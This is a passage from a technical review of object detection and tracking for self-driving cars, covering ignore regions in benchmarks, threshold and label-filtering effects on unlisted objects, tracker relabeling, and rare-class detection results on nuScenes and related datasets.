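The extra void class helped, but its false alarm rate of 22% means it would wrongly flag more than a fifth of an ordinary street, and it lowered accuracy on the known classes by almost ten points. The Bayesian version reached nearly the same AP without training on void. The Dirichlet version had the best AP here, but its false alarm rate was 84.6% on Cityscapes images with pasted-in animals and furniture.

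The void class's AP of 10.3% on Lost & Found may overstate how well it detects unknown objects. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), which introduces a more varied benchmark, attributes the strong results of simple methods on Lost & Found to its similarity to Cityscapes, since the same camera setup recorded both. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) reports that the void class had an AP of 36.6% and a false alarm rate of 63.5% on RoadAnomaly21, the newer benchmark's main set. Random guessing gets an AP equal to the share of scored pixels that unknown objects fill, which is about 14% in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% in Lost & Found. The void class's AP was therefore about two and a half times chance on RoadAnomaly21, compared with more than thirty times chance on Lost & Found.

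One likely reason for the weak results is that void contains so many unrelated things. A network that learns to flag void also learns to flag mountains and the backs of traffic signs. *UGainS* (2023), a method for outlining unknown objects, reports that bridges and tunnels get high anomaly scores because Cityscapes treats them as void. This is a practical problem, since a car that braked for every underpass would be dangerous.

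*UGainS* fine-tunes its network on Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from COCO, a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. Results on Lost & Found have improved greatly since 2019, and *OoDDINO* (2025) reaches an average precision of 93.1% with a false alarm rate of 0.06%. By the argument in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, such results are strong evidence that a method works on streets that look like those in Cityscapes, and weaker evidence that it works on others.

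### What a score can't register

Some form of ignore region is hard to avoid. Without one, a benchmark's creators must either pay to label every distant car and every bicycle in a rack, or penalize detectors for finding the unlabeled ones. Even Blum and colleagues, whose benchmark tests for unknown objects, exclude the Cityscapes void pixels from its scores because those pixels may be borderline cases.

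Mislabeling a hazard inside an ignore region doesn't lower a model's score. A model that labels every trash bin as road and one that labels every trash bin as a car get the same Cityscapes result, as long as they agree on everything else. A team choosing between them by that result could pick the one that labels bins as road, and a car relying on it could drive into them.

Part of this is avoidable in Cityscapes, because the original label files record which void pixels are "dynamic" and which are the hood of the car. An evaluator could count how many dynamic pixels a model labels as road without any new annotation. This isn't possible for a KITTI DontCare area or a Waymo No Label Zone, because the objects there were never labeled.

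## How a detector misses, mislabels or keeps relabeling an object outside its list

Masking affects only training and evaluation. On the road, a detector scores every candidate location against every class on its list, even where the object is a trash bin or cargo tricycle that isn't on the list. A short calculation then determines whether it reports the object and under which class.

### From scores to a report

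Engineers usually convert the network's raw scores z, one per class, into values between 0 and 1 in one of two ways. A softmax makes the K classes and background share a total of 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), where class 0 is background

A sigmoid treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and needs no background score:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

With either design, the detector reports class k only if pₖ is at least the confidence threshold τ. A softmax detector typically considers only the highest-scoring class, while a sigmoid detector can report several classes at one location. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) notes that 3D detectors often have a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, while image detectors for long class lists typically use one softmax across all classes.

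In a hypothetical example, a softmax detector with three classes and a threshold of 0.35 scores a person riding a cargo tricycle 0.34 for vehicle, 0.31 for pedestrian and 0.33 for cyclist. It reports nothing because no class reaches 0.35, even though it assigns a 98% probability to some kind of object and only 2% to background. The same detector scores a half-hidden parked car 0.36 for vehicle, 0.01 for each of the other two classes and 0.62 for background. It reports the car, even though it assigns only a 38% probability to any object being there.

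A softmax detector can miss an object even when it assigns no probability to background, because the threshold applies to the largest class score and not to the total. With K classes, the top score can be as low as 1/K, which is 0.33 for three classes and 0.10 for the ten in the nuScenes benchmark. A finer class list can therefore cause misses. If the detector gives a person 0.3 each for adult, construction worker and police officer, a threshold of 0.35 removes a detection that a single pedestrian class would have kept at 0.9. Peri and colleagues avoid this problem by using sigmoids. Their detector learns three labels for each object, such as child, pedestrian and "object", and because each score is computed separately, raising one does not directly lower another.

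With sigmoids, the tricycle's three scores are weaker evidence because they don't have to add up to a fixed total. If each score is an accurate probability, the chance that at least one of the three classes applies is between 0.34 and 0.98, depending on how much the classes overlap.

An unlisted object may split the scores less evenly than this. If one class dominates, the detector reports the object under that name, like the tiger that a network labeled as a person. If all scores are low, it reports nothing, and the scores give no sign that an object was there. The equations allow all of these outcomes but can't show how often each occurs, because that depends on the scores a trained network gives to real objects. A later section covers tests that measure this. For rare classes that are on the list, Peri and colleagues found that detectors often locate the object and then assign it a related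 class, most often the most common one in its group (adult for people, car for vehicles).

### Absent, ignored or trained as background

The scores also depend on how training treated similar objects. Cargo tricycles, for example, may be absent from the recordings, or they may appear in areas that the loss ignores, or annotators may have boxed them and the training code deleted the boxes because no listed class fits. In the last case, each tricycle's location counts as background.

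The table shows how each condition affects a network that currently gives the tricycle the scores above. Training lowers a score with a positive gradient and raises one with a negative gradient.

| Condition | Loss at the tricycle | Gradient on vehicle / pedestrian / cyclist / background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absent | none | none |
| Present and ignored | none | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Label deleted, softmax | −ln 0.02 = 3.91 | +0.34 / +0.31 / +0.33 / −0.98 |
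| Label deleted, sigmoids | −ln(0.66 × 0.69 × 0.67) = 1.19 | +0.34 / +0.31 / +0.33 / no such score |

With the label deleted, training pushes the network to output background, and pushes harder the better the network has recognized that something is there. Many detectors, including those of Peri and colleagues, reduce this effect with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. For a class that should score zero, a common version of the loss is −p² ln(1 − p). It reduces the gradient on the vehicle score from 0.34 to about 0.10, but training still lowers the score.

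MMDetection3D's typical training pipeline for lidar detectors deletes the labels of objects outside the class list. The name table in the toolkit's *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.nuscenes_dataset* has no entry for the nine nuScenes classes that the benchmark makes void, including strollers, and the loader gives their boxes the label −1. The toolkit's guide, *NuScenes Dataset*, explains that −1 means "ignore", but the pipeline in the same guide then runs a step named ObjectNameFilter. According to its code, this step keeps only boxes whose class is on the list and leaves the lidar points unchanged. A stroller's points still enter the network, but nothing in the remaining labels distinguishes its location from empty road.

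These boxes are therefore treated as background in effect, despite what the guide's wording suggests. The guide's pipeline for detectors that combine several cameras into a view from above includes the same filter, which a comment describes as optional. Its example for single-camera detectors leaves the filter out. Other toolkits may handle these boxes differently.

Peri and colleagues describe pushable and pullable objects as shopping carts, dollies, luggage and trash cans. nuScenes has about twice as many boxes for these objects as for bicycles. A detector trained with those boxes filtered out therefore gets more examples of carts and bins as background than of labeled bicycles.

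The toolkit's KITTI loader also assigns −1 to every type other than car, pedestrian and cyclist. According to a comment in MMDetection3D's *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.kitti_dataset*, the other objects are needed "to avoid collision when sample". This apparently refers to pasting extra objects into a training scene, for which the code must know which places are already taken. The loader removes DontCare areas, so code that trains on its output has no record of where they are.

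By default, both loaders also drop frames without labels. If the filter counts only listed classes, a frame whose only road user is in a wheelchair is left out of training. The training set may then include wheelchair users only in frames that also contain listed objects, where they are treated as background.

How much it harms a detector to train on real objects as background is less clear than the gradients suggest. *Large-Scale Object Discovery and Detector Adaptation from Unlabeled Video* (2017) tested a related case by adapting a detector with objects tracked in unlabeled video. Some tracks had no recognized class, and the paper compared excluding those regions from the background examples with leaving them in. It concludes that leaving them in "does not introduce many errors in practice", but it measured this on known classes, so the result is limited evidence about the effect on unrecognized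 objects.

*Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) uses a two-stage detector, in which one network proposes places that might contain an object of any class and a second network classifies them. In preliminary experiments, the first network found unannotated objects in the background of training images with high confidence. It had not learned to ignore these objects, so the detector may lose them during classification.

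### Several boxes on one object

If engineers lower the threshold to 0.30, the tricycle's scores exceed it in all three classes. The output then depends on how the detector removes overlapping boxes. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

When the procedure runs separately for each class, it never compares the vehicle box with the cyclist box. The detector outputs three boxes in the same place, and a planner that trusts all three has to allow for a vehicle, a pedestrian and a cyclist. When the procedure runs across all classes, it keeps only the vehicle box at 0.34, but it can also delete real objects. Peri and colleagues, who suppress within each class, point out that suppressing across classes can let a pedestrian detection remove a traffic cone next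 to it. The same could happen with an adult pushing a stroller, since their boxes may overlap.

A lower threshold also lets in many boxes with nothing in them. In *SimpleTrack*, Pang, Li and Wang (2021) examined the raw output of CenterPoint, a strong lidar detector, on Waymo Open. Only 10.8% of its vehicle boxes and 5.1% of its pedestrian boxes were correct. Stricter suppression raised these figures to 21.1% and 9.9%, but recall fell from 78% to 74% for vehicles and from 83% to 79% for pedestrians. Some of the boxes counted as false may enclose real things that have no label, but a car can't react to every box.

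### The same object over time

Trackers commonly work from the detector's boxes. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple design that others have built on. In each frame, the tracker predicts each known object's box by assuming constant velocity, matches the predicted boxes to the new detections by overlap or distance, and updates the matched tracks. It creates a track only after several consecutive matches, to keep out false detections, and deletes a track after a set number of frames without a match.

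Suppose a tracker of this type links two detections only if they have the same class, and confirms a track only after detections in three consecutive frames. Linking within a class suits benchmarks that score tracking class by class, as nuScenes does. The table continues the invented example at ten frames per second, with the threshold at 0.35 and a detector that reports only the top-scoring class for each object.

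| Frame | Vehicle / pedestrian / cyclist | Reported class | Consecutive hits in that class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.34 / 0.31 / 0.33 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37 / 0.29 / 0.32 | vehicle | 1 |
| 3 | 0.36 / 0.30 / 0.32 | vehicle | 2 |
| 4 | 0.32 / 0.29 / 0.37 | cyclist | 1 |
| 5 | 0.31 / 0.31 / 0.36 | cyclist | 2 |
| 6 | 0.36 / 0.28 / 0.34 | vehicle | 1 |
| 7 | 0.31 / 0.31 / 0.36 | cyclist | 1 |
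| 8 | 0.30 / 0.36 / 0.32 | pedestrian | 1 |

No score changes by more than 0.05 between frames, yet the reported class changes four times. The detector reports the tricycle in seven of the eight frames, but the tracker never confirms it. Over the eight frames, a car at 50 km/h travels 11 meters.

Confirming tracks sooner wouldn't solve the problem, because each class change would still start a new track and a new velocity estimate. In the design of Weng and colleagues, a new track starts at zero velocity. Starting from two detected positions is not much better. If each position has a typical error of 20 centimeters, a velocity computed from two frames a tenth of a second apart has a typical error of 2.8 meters per second, and bicycles in nuScenes average only 4 meters per second. Fitting a straight line through ten frames reduces the error to about 0.2 meters per second, but a track that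 breaks at every class change never gets ten frames. Investigators of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which a later section covers, found that the system had repeatedly discarded an object's tracking history when its class changed. Detectors such as CenterPoint estimate velocity from several lidar sweeps, so a new track can start with a velocity estimate.

The predicted path can jump as well, if the system uses a different motion model for each class. The tracker of Weng and colleagues applies one model to every class. But with a predictor that relied only on each class's average speed, like the one imagined in the first section, relabeling the tricycle from cyclist to vehicle would move its predicted position after three seconds from 12 meters ahead to 20. Relabeling can also affect which detections are scored. When MMDetection3D converts results for nuScenes scoring, it drops any detection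 beyond a distance limit that depends on its class, so an object between the limits for two classes can vanish from the results when its label changes.

Pang and colleagues give some evidence that broken tracks are a common failure. They analyzed every case on Waymo Open in which a tracker changed an object's identity. In 95% of cases for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians, the old track had ended too early and a new one took over; the rest were mix-ups between two objects. Many tracks ended early because lidar points were sparse or objects blocked each other. The paper doesn't count class changes as a cause, but a change of class is a missed detection for a tracker that links only within a class.

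### Remedies inside the pipeline

The most direct fix is to match detections by position and ignore their class. In the table, the tracker would then confirm the tricycle in frame 4. The state that Weng and colleagues track (position, size, heading, confidence and velocity) doesn't require a class. Box size can still prevent a match, because a detector that labels the tricycle a pedestrian may also draw a pedestrian-sized box. A box 0.7 meters square inside one of 2.5 by 1 meters overlaps it by only 20%, and a strict overlap rule would reject the match. Pang and colleagues use a more lenient measure, with one limit for all classes, that would accept it. The drawback is more wrong links between neighboring objects. For example, when a driver steps out of a parked car, the tracker may attach the driver's box to the car's track.

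Pang and colleagues also use two thresholds. Only boxes above the higher one (0.5 for pedestrians on Waymo Open) start tracks, but a box above the lower one (0.1) can keep an existing track alive if it lies where the motion model predicts. Identity changes fell from 0.46% to 0.08% for vehicles and from 0.96% to 0.42% for pedestrians. If the detector output a box for every class, this method could keep the tricycle's vehicle track alive through frames 4 and 5, where the vehicle score drops to 0.32 and 0.31. An object that never scores above the higher threshold still gets no track. Weak boxes also don't update a track's motion, so the tracker extrapolates from the last good estimate and predicts poorly when a cyclist brakes.

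A system can also smooth class probabilities over time. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), a paper on tracking animals, multiplies each class's probabilities along a track and rescales them to add up to 1:

p̂ₜ(c) = pₜ₋₁(c) × pₜ(c) / Σ pₜ₋₁(m) × pₜ(m), summed over all classes m

Applying the formula cumulatively to the eight frames above keeps the top score above 0.35 from frame 2 onward. The top class still changes three times, compared with four without smoothing, and the final scores are 0.44 for cyclist, 0.37 for vehicle and 0.19 for pedestrian. The formula assumes that each frame is independent evidence, but successive frames show the same object from nearly the same angle. If the eight-frame pattern repeated ten times, the cyclist score would rise to 0.83, although no single frame had scored it above 0.37. The formula also assumes that the tracker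 has already linked the frames correctly, so it can't repair a tracker that links only detections of the same class.

Another version gives each new frame a weight K between 0 and 1 and the accumulated estimate a weight of 1 − K. *Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software* (2023), also about animals, shrinks K toward zero the longer an object stays in view, because its class is unlikely to change. But on a road the apparent class can change, for instance when a cyclist dismounts and walks. If the detector's scores flip from 0.9 cyclist to 0.9 pedestrian, the smoothed label switches to pedestrian after 4 frames with K = 0.2 and after 14 with K = 0.05.

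*Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) stops classifying an object once the tracker is confident enough. It tracks clusters of lidar points before classifying them, which avoids the within-class problem. But one of its four classes is background, so an early, confident mistake could permanently label a real hazard as background.

With a separate objectness score, a detector can report "some object" when the vote is split and no class wins. In a softmax detector, one minus the background probability gives such a score, which is 0.98 for the tricycle. But this score comes from the same network, so it will also be low if training pushed similar objects toward background. *O1O* (2024) describes a detector that instead estimates objectness from how well a proposed box fits an object, without using its class. *Extending One-Stage Detection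 with Open-World Proposals* (2022) applies a similar score during training and removes places that look like unlabeled objects from the classification loss, which changes them from "label deleted" to "ignored" in the earlier table. If the score mistakes background for an object, the network loses a useful background example. A later section covers how well such methods find unknown objects.

The planner could brake for any tracked object in the car's path, whatever its class. The tricycle's label would then matter for predicting where it will go, but not for stopping. However, the car would also brake for things that aren't there. Almost four in five of the vehicle boxes that Pang and colleagues kept after stricter suppression were false. Requiring detections in several consecutive frames filters out many false boxes, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a reflection that stays in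 view. A car at 50 km/h also travels another 1.4 meters during each additional frame of waiting.

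## Rare classes: counts and training experiments

The remedies above work around a missing class. The direct remedy is to add the class to the list and train on its labels. Researchers have tried this on nuScenes, where annotators boxed strollers, children and debris even though the benchmark does not score them separately. The main obstacle is that several of these classes have very few examples.

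### Few boxes and even fewer objects

nuScenes has 208,240 boxes for adults but only 1,072 for strollers, 503 for wheelchairs and 395 for personal-mobility devices. Even these counts overstate the variety that a detector sees, because one object can supply about 40 boxes in a 20-second scene labeled at two frames per second. The boxes could therefore come from as few as 27 strollers, 13 wheelchairs and 10 personal-mobility devices. The true numbers are probably higher, since few objects stay in view for a whole scene, but *NuScenes Dataset*, the data card with these counts, gives only the number of boxes.

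Many of the boxes also contain few lidar points. Dividing the card's lidar points by its boxes gives an average of 77 points per box for cars, 10 for adults, 8 for strollers and fewer than 5 for children. Peri and colleagues say that even people struggle to recognize objects like strollers from lidar points alone.

A network trained on very few wheelchairs can memorize them instead of learning what wheelchairs have in common. The network's shared layers also adapt mainly to common classes, which supply most of the training signal. Finally, almost all the examples that train a rare class's output are negative. nuScenes has about 1,100 boxes of other things for each stroller box, and all of them train the stroller output to stay low.

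A short calculation shows how much the negatives matter. Suppose a network can't yet tell children from adults, so it gives every person the same child score p. With n₁ children and n₀ adults, the cross-entropy loss on that score is

L = −n₁ ln p − n₀ ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = n₁ / (n₁ + n₀). With the nuScenes counts, that is 2,066 / 210,306, or about 1%. The adult score settles at 99%, and the detector reports every child as an adult. To report a child as a child, the network needs evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 100 to 1, and five lidar points rarely provide it.

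### Repeating rare examples

A common response is to show the network rare examples more often. *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that won the 2019 nuScenes detection challenge. For each of the ten benchmark classes, the team drew 12,810 lidar scans containing that class, allowing duplicates. This increased the training set from 28,130 scans to 128,100, and the number of bicycle boxes from 9,478 to 58,276.

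Copying scans that contained rare objects lowered the ratio of cars to bicycles only from 44 to 34. Cars appear in 98% of the original scans, so copying a scan for its bicycle usually copies some cars too, and car boxes rose from 413,318 to 1,962,556. The team also cut labeled objects out of some scans and pasted them onto the ground in others, adding six bicycles but only two cars to each scan.

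Neither step shows the network a bicycle it has not seen before. In the calculation above, copying every child box ten times would raise the child score from 1% to 9% for adults as well as children. Peri and colleagues point out that resampling leads a detector to report more rare objects that aren't there. When they turned augmentation off for the last 5 of 20 passes through the data, CenterPoint's mAP rose from 4.3% to 7.4% on the six rarest classes they scored and fell from 77.1% to 73.8% on the five most common.

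Zhu and colleagues also divided the network's final layers into six separate heads, each responsible for one or two classes. They grouped classes with similar shapes, such as motorcycles and bicycles, so that the classes could share features. Cars got their own head because they would have dominated trucks and construction vehicles in a shared one. In step-by-step tests, pasting raised mAP from 35.7% to 37.7%, resampling raised it to 42.6%, and grouped heads raised it to 44.9%. Zhu and colleagues credit grouping with the largest contribution, but by these figures resampling added more than twice as much. After further changes to the network, AP for bicycles reached 22.3%, compared with 1.6% for PointPillars.

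### Eighteen classes instead of ten

The ten classes in these tests had all passed the nuScenes threshold of 10,000 boxes. Peri and colleagues extended training and scoring to 18 classes. They split pedestrians into adults, children, construction workers and police officers, and added strollers, personal-mobility devices, emergency vehicles, debris and pushable objects. The 18 classes exclude wheelchairs and animals, so even this benchmark can't test whether a detector finds a wheelchair user.

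Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) continue this work in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, and the latest version of their paper, from 2026, includes recent detectors. They found that grouped heads fail with the longer class list. The adapted design has seven heads, one of which has to cover pushable objects, debris, strollers, personal-mobility devices and emergency vehicles, which have little in common. Each head also has many parameters of its own, so it easily overfits to a few examples.

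Their alternative is a single, larger head that all classes share, with only one small layer per class. It raised CenterPoint's mAP on the 18 classes from 31.2% to 39.2%. With the shared head, going from 10 to 18 classes also hurt common classes less. Average AP on the nine classes that both lists define in the same way, such as cars and trucks, fell from 61% to 49% with grouped heads, but only from 62% to 60% with the shared head. Some of the difference may come from a second change, which stopped boxes of one class from suppressing boxes of another.

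Training on the class hierarchy from the previous section added 1.2 points to CenterPoint's mAP. Stroller AP rose from 4.3% to 8.7%, but child AP stayed at 0.1%. PointPillars also gained 1.2 points overall but lost half a point on the six rarest classes. Multiplying the fine-class score by the coarser ones at inference helped CenterPoint on rare classes and hurt it on common ones.

### Adding a separately trained camera detector

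Adding camera data produced larger gains. Lidar measures position well but gives little information about what an object is, while images are better for identifying objects than for locating them. Peri and colleagues first tried a simple filter that kept a lidar detection only if a camera-based 3D detector had also detected something nearby. This raised stroller AP from 8.7% to 31.6% and child AP from 0.1% to 5.3%.

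Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detector with one that draws flat boxes in the image, which is a more mature technique and can learn from much larger datasets. Their method, called late fusion because it combines finished detections, works as follows:

1. Project each lidar box into the camera image and match it to the camera box that overlaps it sufficiently.
2. Discard camera boxes without a match, and multiply the scores of unmatched lidar boxes by 0.4.
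3. If the two detectors disagree on the class, keep the lidar box but use the camera's class and score.
4. If they agree, combine the scores, after adjusting them to comparable scales.

The last step uses Bayes' rule and assumes that, given the class c, the two sensors provide independent evidence:

p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | lidar) / p(c)

Suppose the camera gives a candidate a 0.6 probability of being a stroller, lidar gives it 0.2, and strollers make up 10% of candidates. The product for "stroller" is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1.2, and for "not a stroller" it is 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.36. The combined probability is 1.2 / 1.56, or 0.77. This is higher than either score because even lidar's 0.2 is twice the 10% starting rate. In practice, Ma and colleagues tune p(c) for each class to maximize its AP on the validation data, which they also use for scoring, so the result is probably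 somewhat inflated.

The table shows CenterPoint's AP at three stages and the number of boxes for each class. The last column includes the hierarchy, late fusion and extra training images for the camera detector.

| Class | Boxes | Grouped heads | Shared head | With late fusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 208,240 | 81.2% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| Pushable or pullable object | 24,605 | 21.7% | 32.7% | 57.2% |
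| Construction worker | 9,161 | 14.2% | 22.2% | 63.9% |
| Debris | 3,016 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.1% | 4.3% | 45.4% |
| Police officer | 727 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% |
| Emergency vehicle | 687 | 0.1% | 10.3% | 28.0% |
| Personal mobility | 395 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 42.3% |
| Mean of all 18 classes | | 31.2% | 39.2% | 57.0% |

Fusion itself added 7.7 points to the mean. Extra images with 2D boxes added 4.5, adjusting the scores 2.3 and the Bayesian combination 2.1.

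AP depends on more than the number of boxes. Personal-mobility devices have the fewest boxes but score well above debris, which has almost eight times as many. Scooters look much alike, while debris has no typical shape. Chance may also play a part. The validation recordings contain only some of the 395 personal-mobility boxes, so a few objects could determine that score. Ma and colleagues report that random variation between training runs is below 1%, but that doesn't account for which objects happened to be in the validation set.

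### The best results so far

In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) use OWLv2, a general-purpose image detector trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs. They argue that resampling is limited because it reuses the same few examples, while OWLv2 has learned from rare objects in other data. A second general-purpose model estimates the distance to each pixel, so the system can convert OWLv2's 2D boxes into 3D candidates, which it then refines together with candidates from lidar.

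| Detector on nuScenes | mAP, 18 classes | mAP, six rarest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CenterPoint, shared head (lidar only) | 39.2% | 3.5% |
| CCF, a 2026 detector trained jointly on lidar and cameras | 47.1% | 9.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | 54.6% | 27.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | 57.0% | 29.2% |
| Ma and colleagues, with perfect camera boxes | 77.1% | 73.6% |

In the last row, human labels replaced the camera detector's output. The result suggests that the lidar detector finds most rare objects and that recognizing them is the larger problem. Yang and colleagues object that methods of this kind rely on lidar to find everything, which fails for small or distant objects. Ma and colleagues measured an average recall of 95.5% for people, but most of those people are adults, so recall for distant children could be much lower. The method Ma and colleagues use can't recover an object that lidar missed,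 because it discards unmatched camera boxes. It lost heavily hidden cars that the camera detector had found. The converted camera boxes of Yang and colleagues can fill such gaps, though their system scores slightly lower overall.

Two other papers address the shortage of examples differently. *VERIA* (2026) generates images of rare objects, adds matching artificial lidar points and filters out implausible results. This improved rare-class detection on nuScenes and on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, and it covers more variation than copying existing objects would. *SemLT3D* (2026) reports consistent gains over existing camera-only detectors on the 18 classes. The best camera-only detector that Ma and colleagues tested had a mAP of 4.7% on the six rarest classes, so those gains start from a low base.

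More data also helps. On Argoverse 2, which has more examples of its rare classes, CenterPoint reached 30.2% on the rarest group without camera data, and late fusion raised this to 45.3%.

A long class list and varied recordings are not enough by themselves for a model to recognize rare classes well. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) presents 100,000 separately chosen traffic scenes from 14 European countries. When the team trained CenterPoint on them, nearly half of the classes they analyzed had an AP below 10%. Distance explains part of this, because they scored objects up to 250 meters away and the detector found almost nothing beyond 150 meters. But in a test that involved only classifying traffic signs, accuracy was 93.4% for the ten most common types of sign and 65.4% for the ten least common, even after the team had excluded types with fewer than ten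 validation examples.

### Partial credit for related classes

A detector that reports a child as an adult has made a less dangerous mistake than one that reports nothing. Standard AP doesn't distinguish between them, so Peri and colleagues introduced a hierarchical AP. It uses the nuScenes class tree, in which children and adults are siblings under pedestrian. To compute it for class c, an evaluator treats each detection of c in one of three ways:

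- If it lies on an object of class c, it counts as correct.
- If it lies on an object of a sibling class, the evaluator ignores it.
- Otherwise, it counts as false.

A looser version ignores detections that lie on an object of any other class.

The hierarchical rule does not penalize a detector for labeling an adult as a child, but it also gives no credit for detecting a child under the wrong class, which is the case that motivated the rule. Suppose a scene has ten children, and a detector correctly labels eight of them as children but also labels eight adults as children. Its precision is 50% under the ordinary rule and 100% under the hierarchical one, while its recall is 80% under both. If a second detector labels all ten children as adults, its child AP is zero under both rules, because it made no "child" detections and all ten children count as missed.

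The results fit this reading. With the shared head, CenterPoint's child AP is 0.1% under all three versions of the metric. With late fusion, child AP rises from 32.1% to 44.7% when the evaluator ignores confusion with sibling classes, and construction worker AP rises from 63.9% to 73.5%. Ignoring confusion with all other classes adds at most a few more points, so most of the ignored errors were between siblings.

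As noted in the previous section, the detector tends to confuse rare classes with the most common class in their group. That finding is based only on detections within two meters of a labeled object in the group, so it doesn't show how many children the detector missed altogether.

### Rare objects inside common classes

Adding classes doesn't remove the long tail, because common classes also contain rare objects. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, studied this at Waymo within a single class, vehicles. About 96% of vehicles in Waymo Open are between 3 and 7 meters long. A detector trained on all the labels reached an AP of 90.0% on vehicles in that range and 60.2% on longer ones.

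Length was only a convenient check, so to find rare vehicles of any kind, the team fitted a probability model to the detector's internal description of each object, which is a list of numbers. An object counts as rare if few others have similar descriptions. The rarest included trucks, flatbed trailers, a motorcycle under a trailer, and boxes around vehicle parts such as a loading ramp. Some were labeling mistakes. No reasonable class list would have an entry for each of these.

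The team then tested whether labeling such objects helps. They trained a detector on 10% of the recordings and used it to search the rest. People labeled the 1,268 rarest tracks, about 3% of the remaining tracks, and a stronger offline model labeled the others. AP on long vehicles rose to 57.1%, from 43.6% without the extra human labels. With twice as many human-labeled tracks, the detector matched one trained entirely on human labels.

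Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones, such as a car that is almost completely hidden. More examples help with rare objects but cannot restore missing lidar points. In a version of the experiment without the stronger labeling model, they used the true labels to pick the tracks on which the detector had done worst. AP on long vehicles was 34.1%, no better than the 35.5% from picking tracks at random.

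### Merging rare classes or keeping them apart

Merging a rare class with a similar one lets a detector learn from the examples of both. CenterPoint's AP was 88% for a single pedestrian class but 0.1% for children as a separate class. If the planner treats children and adults alike, a detector with the single class may be just as useful and is easier to train. Some classes are also inherently hard to tell apart. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small child close to the camera looks much like a tall adult far away.

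However, the 88% is not very informative about children. They make up 0.9% of the boxes that the nuScenes benchmark counts as pedestrians, so a detector could miss every child and lose less than one percentage point of pedestrian recall, if the test data has the same proportions. To notice such a failure, an evaluator needs children to be labeled separately, even if the detector has only one output for all pedestrians. The most informative number would be the share of children whom the detector reports as a person of any kind.

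Keeping classes separate in training now hurts detection less than it once did. The loss of about two points on the nine unchanged classes is small compared with the gains in the table above, though those gains also depended on cameras and extra data. A network that learns both broad and fine classes can output "pedestrian" when its confidence in "child" is low. Ma and colleagues discard these broader outputs when they score the detector, so their results don't show how well this would work.

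The evidence favors labeling classes separately in the dataset, then training and scoring models on both the separate and merged classes. Anyone can merge labels later with a short table, but splitting a merged class requires annotators to go through the recordings again. How finely the planner should distinguish classes depends on whether it would drive differently around them.

### What average precision leaves out

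An engineer can't work out from a stroller AP of 45.4% how often a car would fail to detect a stroller. AP summarizes performance across all confidence thresholds, while a car's detector runs at one. AP also scores the boxes in each frame without tracking which stroller they belong to. A detector that finds half the boxes might detect every stroller in half of its frames, in which case a tracker could fill the gaps, or it might miss half of the strollers in every frame.

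AP also does not weight objects by the danger they pose. With late fusion, AP for personal-mobility devices is 48.9% within 30 meters and zero beyond that. For children it is 37.0% within 30 meters and 1.5% beyond. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 meters in just over two seconds. A single figure for each class does not show this difference, which could determine whether the car has time to stop.

Peri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how better detection of rare classes affects planning. For strollers, detecting the adult who usually pushes them may be enough, but not when a stroller is unattended. Unattended strollers matter most, yet overall stroller AP doesn't separate them from those with an adult. They are also a small part of an already small class, and a later section covers how many examples it takes to demonstrate a given recall.

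The score also doesn't measure processing time. The most accurate version of late fusion takes 360 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics processor, even with both detectors running in parallel. A car at 50 km/h travels five meters in that time. Ma and colleagues say such methods need further optimization before a car could use them in real time.

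## Catch-all classes and tests with held-out objects

A detector can learn a rare class only if somebody has named it and labeled examples. Many hazards are not on any class list, so some dataset teams group them in a catch-all class such as "other vehicle". Training and scoring treat a catch-all class like any named class but exclude the void label. A model can output "other vehicle" for a tram and loses points if it labels the tram as a building.

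### Catch-all classes in three datasets

*SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019) labels every lidar point in 43,000 scans from KITTI's recordings, using 28 classes. Three are catch-alls. "Other-vehicle" covers caravans, buses, most trailers and anything on rails. "Other-structure" covers things like scaffolding, bridge posts and roofed bus stops, and "other-object" includes advertising columns.

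The team added these classes for practical reasons. Annotators label an object and then hide its points so that they don't overwrite them while labeling nearby objects. They hide points by label, so an unlabeled object would stay on screen and get in the way. The team writes that leaving such points unlabeled would have made consistent labeling difficult. It also expected that somebody might later split the fallback classes further.

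Behley and colleagues then left other-structure and other-object out of training and scoring because these classes had few points or varied too much, which makes them void for a model. Only other-vehicle and a similar class for paved ground are catch-all classes that models are trained and scored on.

Waymo's classes for lidar points include "Other Vehicle", "Other Ground" and "Undefined", and its classes for camera pixels include "Other Large Vehicle". Judging by its name, "Undefined" is closer to a void label than to a catch-all class. Deployed systems have had catch-all classes too, including the one in the Uber test car involved in the Tempe crash.

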